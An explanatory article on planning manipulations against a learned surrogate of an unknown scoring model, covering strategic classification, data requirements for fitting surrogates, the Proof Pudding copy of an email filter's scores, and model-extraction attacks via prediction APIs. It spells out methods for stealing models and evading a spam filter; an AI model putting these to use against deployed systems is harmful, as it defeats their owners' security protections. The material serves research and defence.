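# Attacks planned on a learned surrogate of an unknown scoring model, and how training data limit them

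## The problem: gaming a score without seeing how it is computed

Lenders, employers, universities and search engines use machine-learning models to turn facts about a person or a web page into a score or a decision. This gives people a reason to change the facts. For example, a borrower might open an extra credit account before applying for a loan, or a student might move to another school to get a better class rank. Researchers call the study of this behaviour strategic classification. In the field's standard model, the decision-maker announces the rule first and the applicant responds knowing it in full. In practice, people seldom know the full rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) accepts full knowledge as a useful worst case but calls it "far from the truth".

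Someone who does not know the scoring rule can still try to copy it. They collect examples of inputs and outcomes, fit a model that gives similar outcomes, search that model for the changes that would benefit them most, and then make those changes for real. The copy will be wrong in places, so the changes that look best on it may not be the best ones on the original. The central question is how much benefit they lose as a result, and how fast that loss shrinks as the data grow.

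Digital lenders in Kenya use apps that compute a credit score from how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have gradually worked out which habits raise their limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app, recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, and offered cash to those whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Disclosing the rule cut the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. This figure measures the decision-maker's loss and does not directly measure what the participants gained, but it suggests that people game a rule more effectively once they know it. Copying the rule gives an attacker part of that knowledge without any disclosure.

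It is less clear whether many people outside research go through the whole process. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists a case in which researchers evaded a commercial email-protection system after training a copy of it. It also describes a study of real attacks on a commercial phishing detector, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without optimizing anything.

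### The loan example and the basic terms

Take a loan applicant whose score depends on two features, say regular saving and bills paid on time. One unit of effort raises either feature by one, and the applicant has one unit to spend. The lender computes

$$f(x) = b + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ is saving, $x_2$ is bills and $b$ is a constant. The applicant does not know the weights 0.5 and 0.4. Effort spent on saving adds 0.5 to the score, and effort spent on bills adds 0.4. An applicant who picks bills therefore gets 80% of what was on offer and loses 20%.

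The rule $f$ is the **scoring function**, which turns an item's features into a number, a decision or a probability of being chosen. The planner, who is the person trying to influence the output of $f$, does not know this function. The **surrogate** $\hat{f}$ is a model that the planner fits to data to imitate $f$. Here it would be a second linear formula with estimated weights in place of the true ones.

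The **manipulation budget** $B$ limits how far the features may move from their starting point $x_0$. If moving them to $x$ has cost $c(x, x_0)$, the limit is $c(x, x_0) \le B$. A common choice is to give each feature a cost per unit of change and add up the costs. These unit costs can differ a lot between features. In the Kenyan experiment, a reward of one cent per text message raised the number of texts by about 24.5 a week, while the same reward for weekend calls to people outside the contact list produced about 1.2 extra calls. Some changes are impossible whatever the budget, so the planner then faces additional constraints. Many papers in strategic classification set no hard budget and instead have the applicant maximize value minus cost. As Podimata explains, the value in these models is either the score itself or a fixed reward for passing a threshold.

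The **plan** is the set of feature changes that comes out best on the surrogate:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \hat{f}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x_0) \le B$$

Replacing $\hat{f}$ by $f$ in this formula gives $x^*$, the best plan possible. The **solution gap** is the shortfall of the first against the second, with both judged on the true scoring function. Writing $G(x) = f(x) - f(x_0)$ for the true gain over the starting point, it is

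$$\text{solution gap} = \frac{G(x^*) - G(\hat{x})}{G(x^*)}$$

For the applicant who chose bills this is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%.

Splitting the effort gives the applicant a gain between 0.4 and 0.5, so it is never better than putting everything into saving. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) proves that, for any linear score with linear costs, the best response puts all the effort into the feature with the lowest ratio of cost to weight. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) derives the same behaviour in a closely related model. An applicant with the wrong weights may therefore put all the effort into the wrong feature.

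The 20% gap depends on this all-or-nothing structure. Suppose instead that each further step on a feature takes more effort than the last, so that the squares of the two changes may sum to at most one. The best plan then changes both features in proportion to their weights and gains about 0.640. An applicant who has the two weights swapped gains about 0.625, only 2.4% less. The error in the weights is the same in both versions, but the plan responds less sharply to it in the second.

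The applicant also doesn't need accurate weights, as long as they are in the right order. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the best plan even though they are badly off, while estimates of 0.44 and 0.46 are close but lead to the wrong one. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, give a similar example in which a decision-maker can take only one of two items, with true values 2.5 and 3. Their survey covers problems where someone optimizes using predictions of unknown quantities, and they call the resulting shortfall regret. Regret is the numerator of the solution gap.

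People get weights wrong in practice, even with help. In the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, and these errors got worse with more features or more unequal weights. The errors came from perception rather than a shortage of data, but a wrong weight has the same consequence whatever its cause.

Paying bills on time may make the applicant a better risk, while opening spare credit accounts may only make them look like one. Strategic classification treats the first as improvement and the second as gaming. The distinction matters a great deal to the lender, but the planner's problem is the same in both cases because it concerns only the score.

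### Three steps and two yardsticks

The planner first collects pairs of feature values and observed outcomes. They then fit the surrogate to this data by adjusting its parameters so that its outputs match the observed outcomes as closely as possible. Finally, they optimize a plan against the surrogate within the budget and apply it to the real system. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors say that a manipulation transfers if it works on both the surrogate and the target model. Errors can enter at each step. There may be too little data, or it may cover the wrong cases. The fit may be poor even with good data, and the search may miss the best plan that the surrogate allows.

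A plan can be compared with doing nothing, which shows whether the effort was worth making, or with a plan made with full knowledge of the scoring function, which shows how much the planner lost by working from a surrogate. The solution gap uses the second comparison. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure based on the same comparison. It divides the effect that a manipulation computed on the surrogate has on the target by the effect of one computed on the target itself.

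Both comparisons are necessary, because a plan can do well on one and badly on the other. If the budget is tiny, even a perfect plan barely beats doing nothing. When only passing a threshold counts, a plan can be worse than doing nothing. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that applicants who have the weights wrong can put effort into changes and still stop short of the threshold, so they get no reward. Others put effort into changes when the lender would have accepted them without any.

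Percentages from different studies also may not be directly comparable, because their denominators differ. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, measure an expected loss, which the planner wants to minimize, and divide the excess loss by the lowest possible loss. In their case study of a credit bureau's network, the loss is 0.56 with no manipulation and 0.325 with the plan they compute. If 0.325 is the lowest possible loss, a hypothetical plan with a loss of 0.39 has a gap of 20% by their formula. As a share of the available improvement, the measure used in the loan example, the gap is about 28%.

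### What the planner can observe

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and so doesn't need a surrogate. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The loan applicant is strictly a gray-box case, because they know which two features count and that the formula is linear, but not the numbers in it. Regulation may also give attackers partial knowledge. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a setting in which the law requires a system to disclose some but not all information about its classifier.

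The planner can get data passively or by querying the model. Passive data are records of what has already happened, such as the features of past applicants and the lender's decisions on them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models applicants who rely on such data. They cannot see the current rule and respond to what they have observed of earlier ones. A query is an input that the planner submits to see the output. If past applicants who saved a lot also tended to pay their bills on time, the records give little indication of which habit raised their scores, but a planner who can query the model can vary one habit while holding the other fixed.

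Attackers differ in how many queries they can make to the model. *SoK* (2026), a study of adversaries who collude, distinguishes no access, a single query, a fixed number of queries and an unlimited number. The single-query case fits malware that gets one try at a detector on the victim's machine. Attackers can also combine queries with observation. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), applicants update their beliefs about the rule from a stream of 2,000 observed decisions, and in one condition they also probe the rule with a probability of 5%.

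How much an attacker learns from each observation depends on the form of the model's output. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of such attacks, distinguishes soft outputs, such as confidence scores, from hard outputs, which are bare decisions. In the loan example, if the lender reports exact scores, the scores of three applicants with suitably different features are enough to solve for both weights and the constant. If the lender says only yes or no, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the applicant needs many answers near the borderline to tell a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.4.

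A third kind of output is a choice among items, as when a customer picks one product from a page. Shi and colleagues model it by giving every item a positive score and letting the probability of choosing item $i$ be its share of the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 1, the first item has a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. Doubling all three scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the relative scores can be inferred from choices. The planner does not need the absolute scores. Because the probabilities depend on relative scores, the planner can make an item less likely to be chosen either by lowering its score or by raising the scores of its rivals.

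### How the fitting works

Most surrogates more complicated than a short formula learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. The **learning rate** sets the size of the steps. Suppose the current estimate of the saving weight is 0.3, the true value is 0.5, and the error is the squared difference. The slope of the error at 0.3 is −0.4, and the update subtracts the learning rate times the slope. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.34, and a much lower rate would need many more steps to get close to 0.5. A learning rate of 1 moves the estimate to 0.7 and the next step returns it to 0.3, so it never settles.

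A **batch** is the group of examples that the training procedure uses to compute one step. An **epoch** is usually one pass through the whole data set, so 1,000 examples in batches of 100 give ten steps per epoch. More epochs bring the surrogate closer to its training data, but they can also lead to **overfitting**, in which the surrogate starts to match accidents of the sample, such as one lucky applicant with poor savings, and gets worse on new cases as a result. Researchers therefore measure learning error, the average distance between the surrogate's outputs and the true ones, on test inputs left out of training.

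### Which side does the learning

So far the applicant has been learning the lender's rule. The study by Shi and colleagues, which tests the central question most directly, reverses these roles. An attacker scans a computer network and picks a machine to break into, and the attacker's preferences among machines are the scoring function. The defender, who runs the network, learns these preferences from past attacks and then changes what the machines show to a scan so that the attacker targets a less valuable machine. For example, the defender might make a Linux server answer like a Windows one.

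| | Loan example | Feature deception, in Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the scoring function | the lender | the attacker |
| Who fits the surrogate and plans | the applicant | the defender |
| What the planner changes | saving or bill payments | what machines show to a scan |
| What the planner observes | scores or decisions | which machine the attacker picks |
| What the planner wants | a higher score | a lower expected loss |

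The mathematics is the same in both columns. A party must learn an unknown function of some features from a sample, and can change those features within a budget. A result on how the defender's solution gap falls with more data therefore applies to any planner, including an attacker who learns a defender's model, provided that the scoring function, the budget and the data are of the same kind. However, "attacker" in that study means the party whose rule someone else is copying, while in most of the literature on surrogates it means the party who makes the copy.

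Data is harder to collect in some settings than in others. A network defender can set up decoy machines, let attackers break into them, and record their choices at no real loss, but a loan applicant cannot apply a thousand times. The party with the scoring function may also respond differently to being studied. An attacker who suspects a decoy can temporarily pick targets against their own preferences to spoil the defender's data, whereas a lender who decided against its own preferences would turn away good customers.

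## Fitting a surrogate to observed outcomes

How a planner fits a surrogate depends on whether the observed outcome is a score, a yes-or-no decision, or a choice among several items. The simplest surrogates for all three use a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m$, and differ only in how they relate this sum to the outcome.

### Scores and decisions

If the lender reveals scores, the planner can use ordinary regression. Given past applicants with features $x_j$ and scores $s_j$, least squares picks the constant and the weights that minimize

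$$\sum_j \left(s_j - b - w\cdot x_j\right)^2$$

A few exact scores are enough if the rule is linear, as in the loan example, but a real lender may round its scores or also use facts that the planner can't see. The scores then scatter around the planner's formula. More data average out random scatter, but halving the error in the weights takes about four times as many applicants. If the hidden facts are correlated with the visible ones, more data do not remove the resulting error. For example, if savers tend to have higher incomes and the lender looks at income, the fitted weight on saving includes part of the effect of income.

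If the lender gives only decisions, the usual tool is logistic regression, which models the probability of approval as

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w\cdot x)}}$$

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of approval is $b + w\cdot x$. The planner picks the constant $b$ and weights $w$ that make the recorded decisions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

Decisions hold much less information than scores. Suppose the true weights on the log-odds of approval are 0.5 for saving and 0.4 for bills. A planner compares 3,200 applicants who have a 50% chance of approval with 3,200 otherwise identical applicants whose one extra unit of saving raises their chance to 62%. The estimate of the saving weight still has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.05, half the difference between the two weights.

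A lender with a strict cutoff causes a different problem. If the lender approves every applicant above the cutoff and rejects every applicant below it, scaling up a set of weights that separates the two groups always makes the recorded decisions more probable, so the estimates grow without limit. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), which fits a similar model to customers' choices, excludes this case by assuming bounds on the choice probabilities. A planner can handle it by penalizing large weights and using only their ratios, since the ratios determine which feature is more worth changing.

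### Choices among items

In the network example, an attacker picks one machine out of $n$, and the defender records which. Shi and colleagues concentrate their theory on scoring functions of the form $f(x) = \exp(w \cdot x)$. If $y_j$ is the machine attacked in observation $j$, the log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \sum_j \left[ w\cdot x^j_{y_j} - \ln \sum_i \exp\left(w\cdot x^j_i\right) \right]$$

This function is concave, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) solves essentially the same optimization problem for games in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The formula has no constant term because only relative scores affect the choices.

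For this scoring function there is also a shortcut that needs no iterative training. Call one setting of all the displayed features a configuration, and let $D(s)$ be the probability that the attacker picks machine $s$ in it. Dividing the probabilities of two machines cancels the sum in the denominator:

$$\frac{D(s)}{D(t)} = \frac{\exp(w\cdot x_s)}{\exp(w\cdot x_t)} = \exp\big(w\cdot(x_s - x_t)\big)$$

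Taking logarithms gives a linear equation in the weights:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,(x_{sk} - x_{tk}) = \ln\frac{D(s)}{D(t)}$$

The defender knows the feature differences on the left and can estimate the right-hand side by counting attacks. With $m$ features there are $m$ unknown weights, so the defender needs $m$ such equations. Shi and colleagues take one from each of $m$ configurations. Stacking them gives $Aw = b$. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the feature differences between the two machines in configuration $i$, and entry $i$ of $b$ holds the log-ratio of their attack probabilities. Replacing the probabilities in $b$ with the observed frequencies gives $\hat b$, and the estimate is $\hat w = A^{-1}\hat b$.

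As a small example, suppose the two features are the number of open ports and the visible traffic, each scaled from 0 to 1, with true weights 0.5 and 0.4. In one configuration, machine $s$ has the maximum number of open ports, machine $t$ has the minimum, and their traffic is equal. In the other, only the traffic differs, again by the full range. $A$ is then the identity matrix, and each log-ratio estimates one weight. If 1,000 attacks on each configuration split 622 to 378 and 599 to 401, the estimates are $\ln(622/378) \approx 0.498$ and $\ln(599/401) \approx 0.401$. These counts are close to their expected values, but in a typical sample of this size, each estimate would be off by about 0.065.

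The shortcut wastes some data because it uses only one pair from each configuration, even though a configuration with many machines yields several equations. Maximum likelihood uses every choice. It also works when no configuration occurs twice, whereas the shortcut needs repeated configurations to compute the frequencies whose logarithms it takes.

### How many observations are enough

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a number of observations that is sufficient for the shortcut. If the defender collects on the order of

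$$\frac{\alpha^4 m^4}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}$$

attacks on each of $m$ configurations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned $\hat f(x)$ is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the true $f(x)$, for every possible $x$. "On the order of" leaves out a constant multiplier.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $m$ | number of features, and of configurations |
| $n$ | number of machines the attacker chooses among |
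| $\rho$ | smallest probability that the attacker picks any given machine, in any configuration |
| $\alpha$ | most that $A^{-1}$ can magnify an error, for the best pair of machines |
| $\epsilon$ | allowed relative error in the learned scores |
| $\delta$ | allowed probability that the guarantee fails |

More precisely, $\alpha$ is the largest value of $|A^{-1}y|/|y|$ over all non-zero vectors $y$, where $|y|$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The guarantee holds for every possible $x$, which matters to a planner because the plan will usually involve feature values that nobody has displayed before. Shi and colleagues then use this guarantee to bound the loss from planning on $\hat f$.

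The theorem asks for more data than its own proof requires. The proof begins with a lemma from Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*: about $\ln(n/\delta)/(\rho\epsilon'^2)$ observations bring every attack frequency within a factor $1+\epsilon'$ of the true probability. Each entry of $\hat b$ is the log-ratio of two such frequencies, so it is off by at most $2\epsilon'$. Writing $e = \hat b - b$ for the errors, the total over $m$ entries satisfies $|e| \le 2\epsilon' m$. The error in the weights is $\hat w - w = A^{-1}e$, and by the definition of $\alpha$,

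$$|\hat w - w| \le \alpha\,|e| \le 2\alpha m\,\epsilon'$$

The proof needs this to be at most $\epsilon/2$, so $\epsilon' = \epsilon/(4\alpha m)$ is small enough. Substituting that into the lemma, with $\delta/m$ as the allowed failure probability for each configuration, gives

$$\frac{\alpha^2 m^2}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}$$

Shi and colleagues instead bound the relative error of the weights and then convert it to an absolute error. This introduces an extra factor of $\alpha m$, which is squared in the sample size. Their theorem is correct but loose, and they use the direct inequality in the proof of their Theorem 2. The direct version is never worse, because $\alpha m$ is at least 1. With 12 features and $\alpha = 1$, it reduces $\alpha^4m^4 = 20{,}736$ to $\alpha^2m^2 = 144$.

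Wu and colleagues' bound for their own problem grows only in proportion to $m$, here the number of strategies open to the side that moves first. The tightened bound above comes to $m^3$ over all configurations. Most of this difference is due to how the two papers measure error. Shi and colleagues limit the total error over all the weights, while Wu and colleagues limit the average error per entry, and converting between them accounts for the factor of $m^2$.

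Even the tightened bound overstates how much data is needed. In the two-feature example, a normal approximation suggests that about 3,200 attacks per configuration put the two weights in the right order 97.5% of the time. With the constants from the proofs filled in, the tightened bound requires nearly 100,000 to guarantee the same thing. Shi and colleagues also needed far less data in simulations than Theorem 1 specifies. The bounds are more useful for showing what makes learning hard than for deciding how much data to collect.

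One difficulty is a small $\rho$. Since the $n$ probabilities sum to one, $\rho$ is at most $1/n$, so the required data grow at least in proportion to the number of machines. $\rho$ also shrinks when the attacker chooses very consistently. If the attacker picks the better of two machines except once in 3,000 times, the defender needs thousands of observations to see a single exception, and the log-ratio depends entirely on how common those exceptions are. By contrast, someone who sometimes picks the worse option reveals how much worse it is, which Wu and colleagues call "the blessing of bounded rationality."

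### Why the features must vary

The factor $\alpha$ depends on which feature values the data cover, and can easily matter more than the number of observations. Take the same two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, but suppose that machines with more open ports also tend to have more traffic. The feature differences in the two configurations are now (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1):

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & -4.74 \\ -4.74 & 5.26 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = 10$$

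The true log-ratios are 0.86 and 0.85. Suppose sampling error changes them to 0.84 and 0.87, which means misjudging two attack shares of about 70% by less than half a percentage point each. The estimated weights are then 0.3 and 0.6, so the defender believes that traffic matters twice as much as open ports, when it actually matters less. In the original design, where $A$ is the identity, the same two errors would have given weights of 0.48 and 0.42, which are in the right order. The correlated design magnifies the error in the difference between the weights tenfold, so the defender would need roughly a hundred times as many observations to estimate that difference with the same precision.

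If machines always differ by the same amount on both features, no amount of data can determine the two weights separately. Every equation then contains only the sum $w_1 + w_2 = 0.9$, so weights of 0.5 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.2 and 0.7. A feature that never varies drops out of the equations. In choice data, so does a feature that changes over time but is always the same for all the machines on offer. A defender who makes every machine look like Windows one week and like Linux the next learns nothing from this about which system the attacker prefers.

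A planner can easily miss this problem because the surrogate may still predict well. For the difference (1, 0.9), the wrong weights of 0.3 and 0.6 give a log-ratio of 0.84, and the true value is 0.86. Test cases in which ports and traffic rise and fall together would therefore show almost no error. But the surrogate is wrong by 40% for a plan that adds open ports to one machine without changing its traffic. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) similarly notes that traffic models can fit well even when their parameters are not identified. Haghtalab and colleagues warn that data from a region of poor strategies can support accurate predictions there without revealing the best strategy.

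They also work out how much variety is enough in their problem. A defender chooses how often to guard each of $n$ targets, and each target's appeal to the attacker is a linear function of that frequency. Each function has a slope and a constant, and one constant is arbitrary, which leaves $2n-1$ unknowns. Every guarding strategy gives $n-1$ equations, so two strategies fall one equation short and three are enough. The three must differ, and the bound on the number of observations grows with $1/\nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the smallest difference between any two of them on any target. Halving $\nu$ therefore requires four times as many observations under this bound.

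A few configurations that are far apart can give better estimates than many distinct ones. In simulated games, Wu and colleagues got clearly better estimates from 10 well-separated strategies, each repeated many times, than from sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 strategies with fewer observations each. They note that for a general set of strategies, inverting the matrix may magnify the error without limit. A planner who controls the features can avoid this by varying one feature at a time over its full range, as in the first example, because doing so keeps $\alpha$ at 1 or below, but a planner who has only historical records is limited to the variation they contain.

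All of this assumes that an item's score depends only on its own features. Customers may care more about price when everything on the page is expensive, in which case the weights change with the choice set. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) analyses a model in which the weights depend on the average features of the items on offer. With $d$ features, the model needs at least $d+1$ choice sets whose averages differ sufficiently, and enough variety among the items within them.

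### Contaminated data

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers an attacker who deliberately spoils the defender's data by altering a fraction $\gamma$ of the observations in each configuration. If

$$\gamma \le \frac{\epsilon\rho}{4\alpha m}$$

the defender can still learn the scoring function to within a factor of $1+3\epsilon$ instead of $1+\epsilon$.

In the two-feature example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the tolerance is only about 0.9% of the data when the features vary separately and about 0.07% when they move together. It shrinks with $\rho$ because a few false choices can greatly change the apparent popularity of a rarely chosen item. If an item's true share is 1%, false choices amounting to half a percent of the data raise its apparent share to about 1.5%. Collecting more data does not help if the same fraction is false, because the errors all push in the same direction and do not average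 out. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, though, so more contamination need not ruin the estimate, especially if it comes from careless record-keeping rather than an adversary.

### What changes with a neural network

A weighted sum cannot represent a rule such as "open ports attract an attacker only on machines with little traffic" unless the planner adds a feature for that combination by hand. A neural network can learn such combinations from data, so Shi and colleagues also simulate an attacker whose scoring function is a small three-layer network. With 12 features, the network has nearly 600 weights, compared with 12 for the weighted sum.

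The log-ratio of two choice frequencies still estimates $\ln f(x_s) - \ln f(x_t)$, but this difference is no longer linear in the parameters, so the defender cannot solve for them by inverting a matrix and has to maximize the likelihood iteratively. Shi and colleagues use RMSProp, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The likelihood is no longer concave, and they note that RMSProp may not find the best solution.

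The parameters are also no longer unique, because swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same. For the same reason, the likelihood can't be concave in general. If it were, the average of two best solutions would be just as good, but averaging a network's parameters with those of its swapped version usually gives a different and worse function.

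In the simulations, training brought the network's learning error below 0.15, so on average the surrogate assigned less than 15% of the probability to the wrong machines. The parameter error was still larger than for the simple scoring function. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of a more complicated likelihood surface and as part of the reason plans based on the network did worse. The first inference is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because a surrogate with its hidden units in a different order would have a large parameter error and still produce perfect plans. The more serious worry is that two networks can make the same predictions on nearly all the test cases but different ones for the unusual feature values that a plan would use.

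Flexible surrogates also need more varied data. Haghtalab and colleagues extend their analysis from straight lines to any function whose slope is at most $L$. Three strategies were enough for straight lines, but for these functions their method uses $24L/\epsilon + 1$, or 241 for a maximum slope of 1 and an error of 0.1. The number of observations they require of each strategy grows exponentially with $L/\epsilon$. These numbers are sufficient for one method, and a neural network may need far fewer if the true function is simple.

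### Proof Pudding: a copy fitted to leaked scores

The email-filter case mentioned earlier is an example of fitting a surrogate to revealed scores. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for copying the scoring system in Proofpoint's email filter, a project known as Proof Pudding. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, the filter put its scores in email headers. The researchers sent many emails through it, collected the scores, and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in each email. They then found the words that most influenced the copy's scores and used them to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists this as a vulnerability in versions of the product up to September 2019.

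MITRE ATLAS describes the emails as bypassing the filter. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the attack achieved and rates its severity as low, at 3.7 on a ten-point scale. It says the copied number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Both accounts can be right about the score, since an email can get a better interim score and still fail a later check. If Proofpoint's description is correct, even a perfect copy of that score would have been an incomplete surrogate for the product's decision whether to block an email.

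## Choosing the data by query: model extraction

The Proof Pudding researchers wrote the emails they sent through the filter, so they chose their surrogate's training data. This approach is called **model extraction**. An attacker submits inputs to a target model, records the outputs, and fits a surrogate to the pairs. Choosing the inputs lets the attacker avoid the correlated records discussed in the last section and see each output before sending the next query. But queries may cost money or attract attention, so researchers judge an extraction method by how closely the surrogate matches the target after a given number of queries.

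### Solving for the weights

The easiest target is a logistic model that reports exact probabilities. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that host such models and charge for each prediction. As in the logistic regression of the last section, the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of a reported probability $p$ equal $b + w\cdot x$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown $b$ and $w$. With $d$ features there are $d$ weights and one constant, and $d+1$ queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. Suppose the lender's constant is −1 and the weights are again 0.5 for saving and 0.4 for bills:

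| Saving | Bills | Reported probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26894 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37754 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.35434 | −0.6 |

The top row gives the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives both weights. In the last section, 6,400 recorded decisions still left a standard error of 0.05 on a single weight. But the method depends on precise outputs. If the lender rounded to one decimal place, the last two probabilities would both be 0.4 and these three queries could not separate the weights.

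Tramèr and colleagues trained target models on public data sets and then extracted them. Extracting the logistic models with two outcomes took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner used to train the model.

The same approach is less exact on neural networks, where the attacker has to approximate the parameters by gradient descent, as with the network surrogate in the last section. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on 98.2% of test cases, and 4,450 queries raised this to 99.9%.

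Decision trees need another method because their outputs jump instead of changing smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues used the reported confidence value to identify which leaf of the tree an input had reached. They then varied one feature at a time to find the values at which the leaf changed. This exactly recovered a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves in 1,722 queries. The service also accepted inputs with missing features, and a version of the attack that used this needed only 1,150 queries.

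### When the target returns only labels

A yes or no shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. Suppose the same lender approves anyone whose probability exceeds one half, which means $0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 > 1$. The attacker leaves bills at zero and finds that the lender rejects a saving level of 0 and approves one of 10. By testing the midpoint and halving the interval ten times, the attacker locates the boundary, at 2, to within 0.01. With saving at zero instead, ten more queries locate the boundary for bills at 2.5. The weight on bills is therefore 2/2.5, or 80%, of the weight on saving.

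This takes about twenty queries instead of three and gives only the ratio of the weights, which is all a planner needs. When Tramèr and colleagues withheld the probabilities, a method of this kind from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations took.

**Active learning** can reduce the number of queries needed by choosing inputs where the current surrogate is least certain. The attacker labels some random inputs, fits a surrogate, and picks new inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary, where its predicted probability is close to one half. They query those, refit and repeat. Querying an input that the surrogate already approves with 99% confidence will probably add little information. The halving search above is a simple case of active learning because it queries the midpoint, where the attacker knows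 least about the answer.

With 827 queries on average, this method produced copies that matched Tramèr and colleagues' linear targets on over 99% of tested inputs. It clearly beat random querying. It also beat Lowd and Meek's method when queries were few, but did worse once there were enough for a separate line search on every feature. One weakness is that the attacker uses the surrogate to choose where to query, so if an early surrogate is wrong about some region with high confidence, the attacker may never send a query there.

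Some systems return explanations of their decisions as well as a probability. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday survey attacks that use these explanations in a September 2026 paper, also titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") but unrelated to the one on colluding adversaries. One such explanation is the gradient, which shows how much the output would change with each feature. For a linear model, a single gradient contains all the weights. The survey also describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. How easy a target is to copy therefore depends heavily on what it returns, even if its parameters are equally secret in every case.

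### Good enough to attack, or good enough to agree

Papernot and colleagues did not try to recover parameters at all. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they trained a substitute network on labels from the target, computed manipulations that fooled the substitute, and applied them to the target. They started from a small seed set and enlarged it with synthetic inputs. If the target gives input $x$ the label $y$, the new input is

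$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_y(x)\big)$$

where $J_y(x)$ holds the derivatives of the substitute's output for label $y$ with respect to each feature, and $\lambda$ is the step size. Each feature moves up or down by $\lambda$ according to the sign of its derivative. The attacker asks the target to label the new inputs, adds them to the set and retrains. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), the purpose is to approximate the target's decision boundaries, and accuracy is secondary.

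Every round doubles the data set, so $n$ seeds require $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. A hundred seeds grow to 6,400 inputs after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), stops the doubling after $\sigma$ rounds and then adds $\kappa$ randomly selected new inputs per round, for a total of $n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma)$. Starting from a hundred seeds, with three rounds of doubling and 400 new inputs in each later round, ten rounds take 3,600 queries.

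The review gives success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the target need not be a neural network, since only the substitute has to be differentiable, and that the attack also worked on decision trees. These rates measure transfer, not the solution gap, because they don't show whether an attacker with full knowledge could have succeeded with a smaller change.

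Jagielski and colleagues, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), separated two goals that earlier work had often treated as one. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service cares about **accuracy**, how often the copy gives the right answer. Someone preparing an attack cares about **fidelity**, how often the copy gives the same answer as the target, including the target's mistakes. Suppose a lender's model and a copy of it are each right about 90% of applicants. They agree on every applicant if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if their mistakes never overlap.

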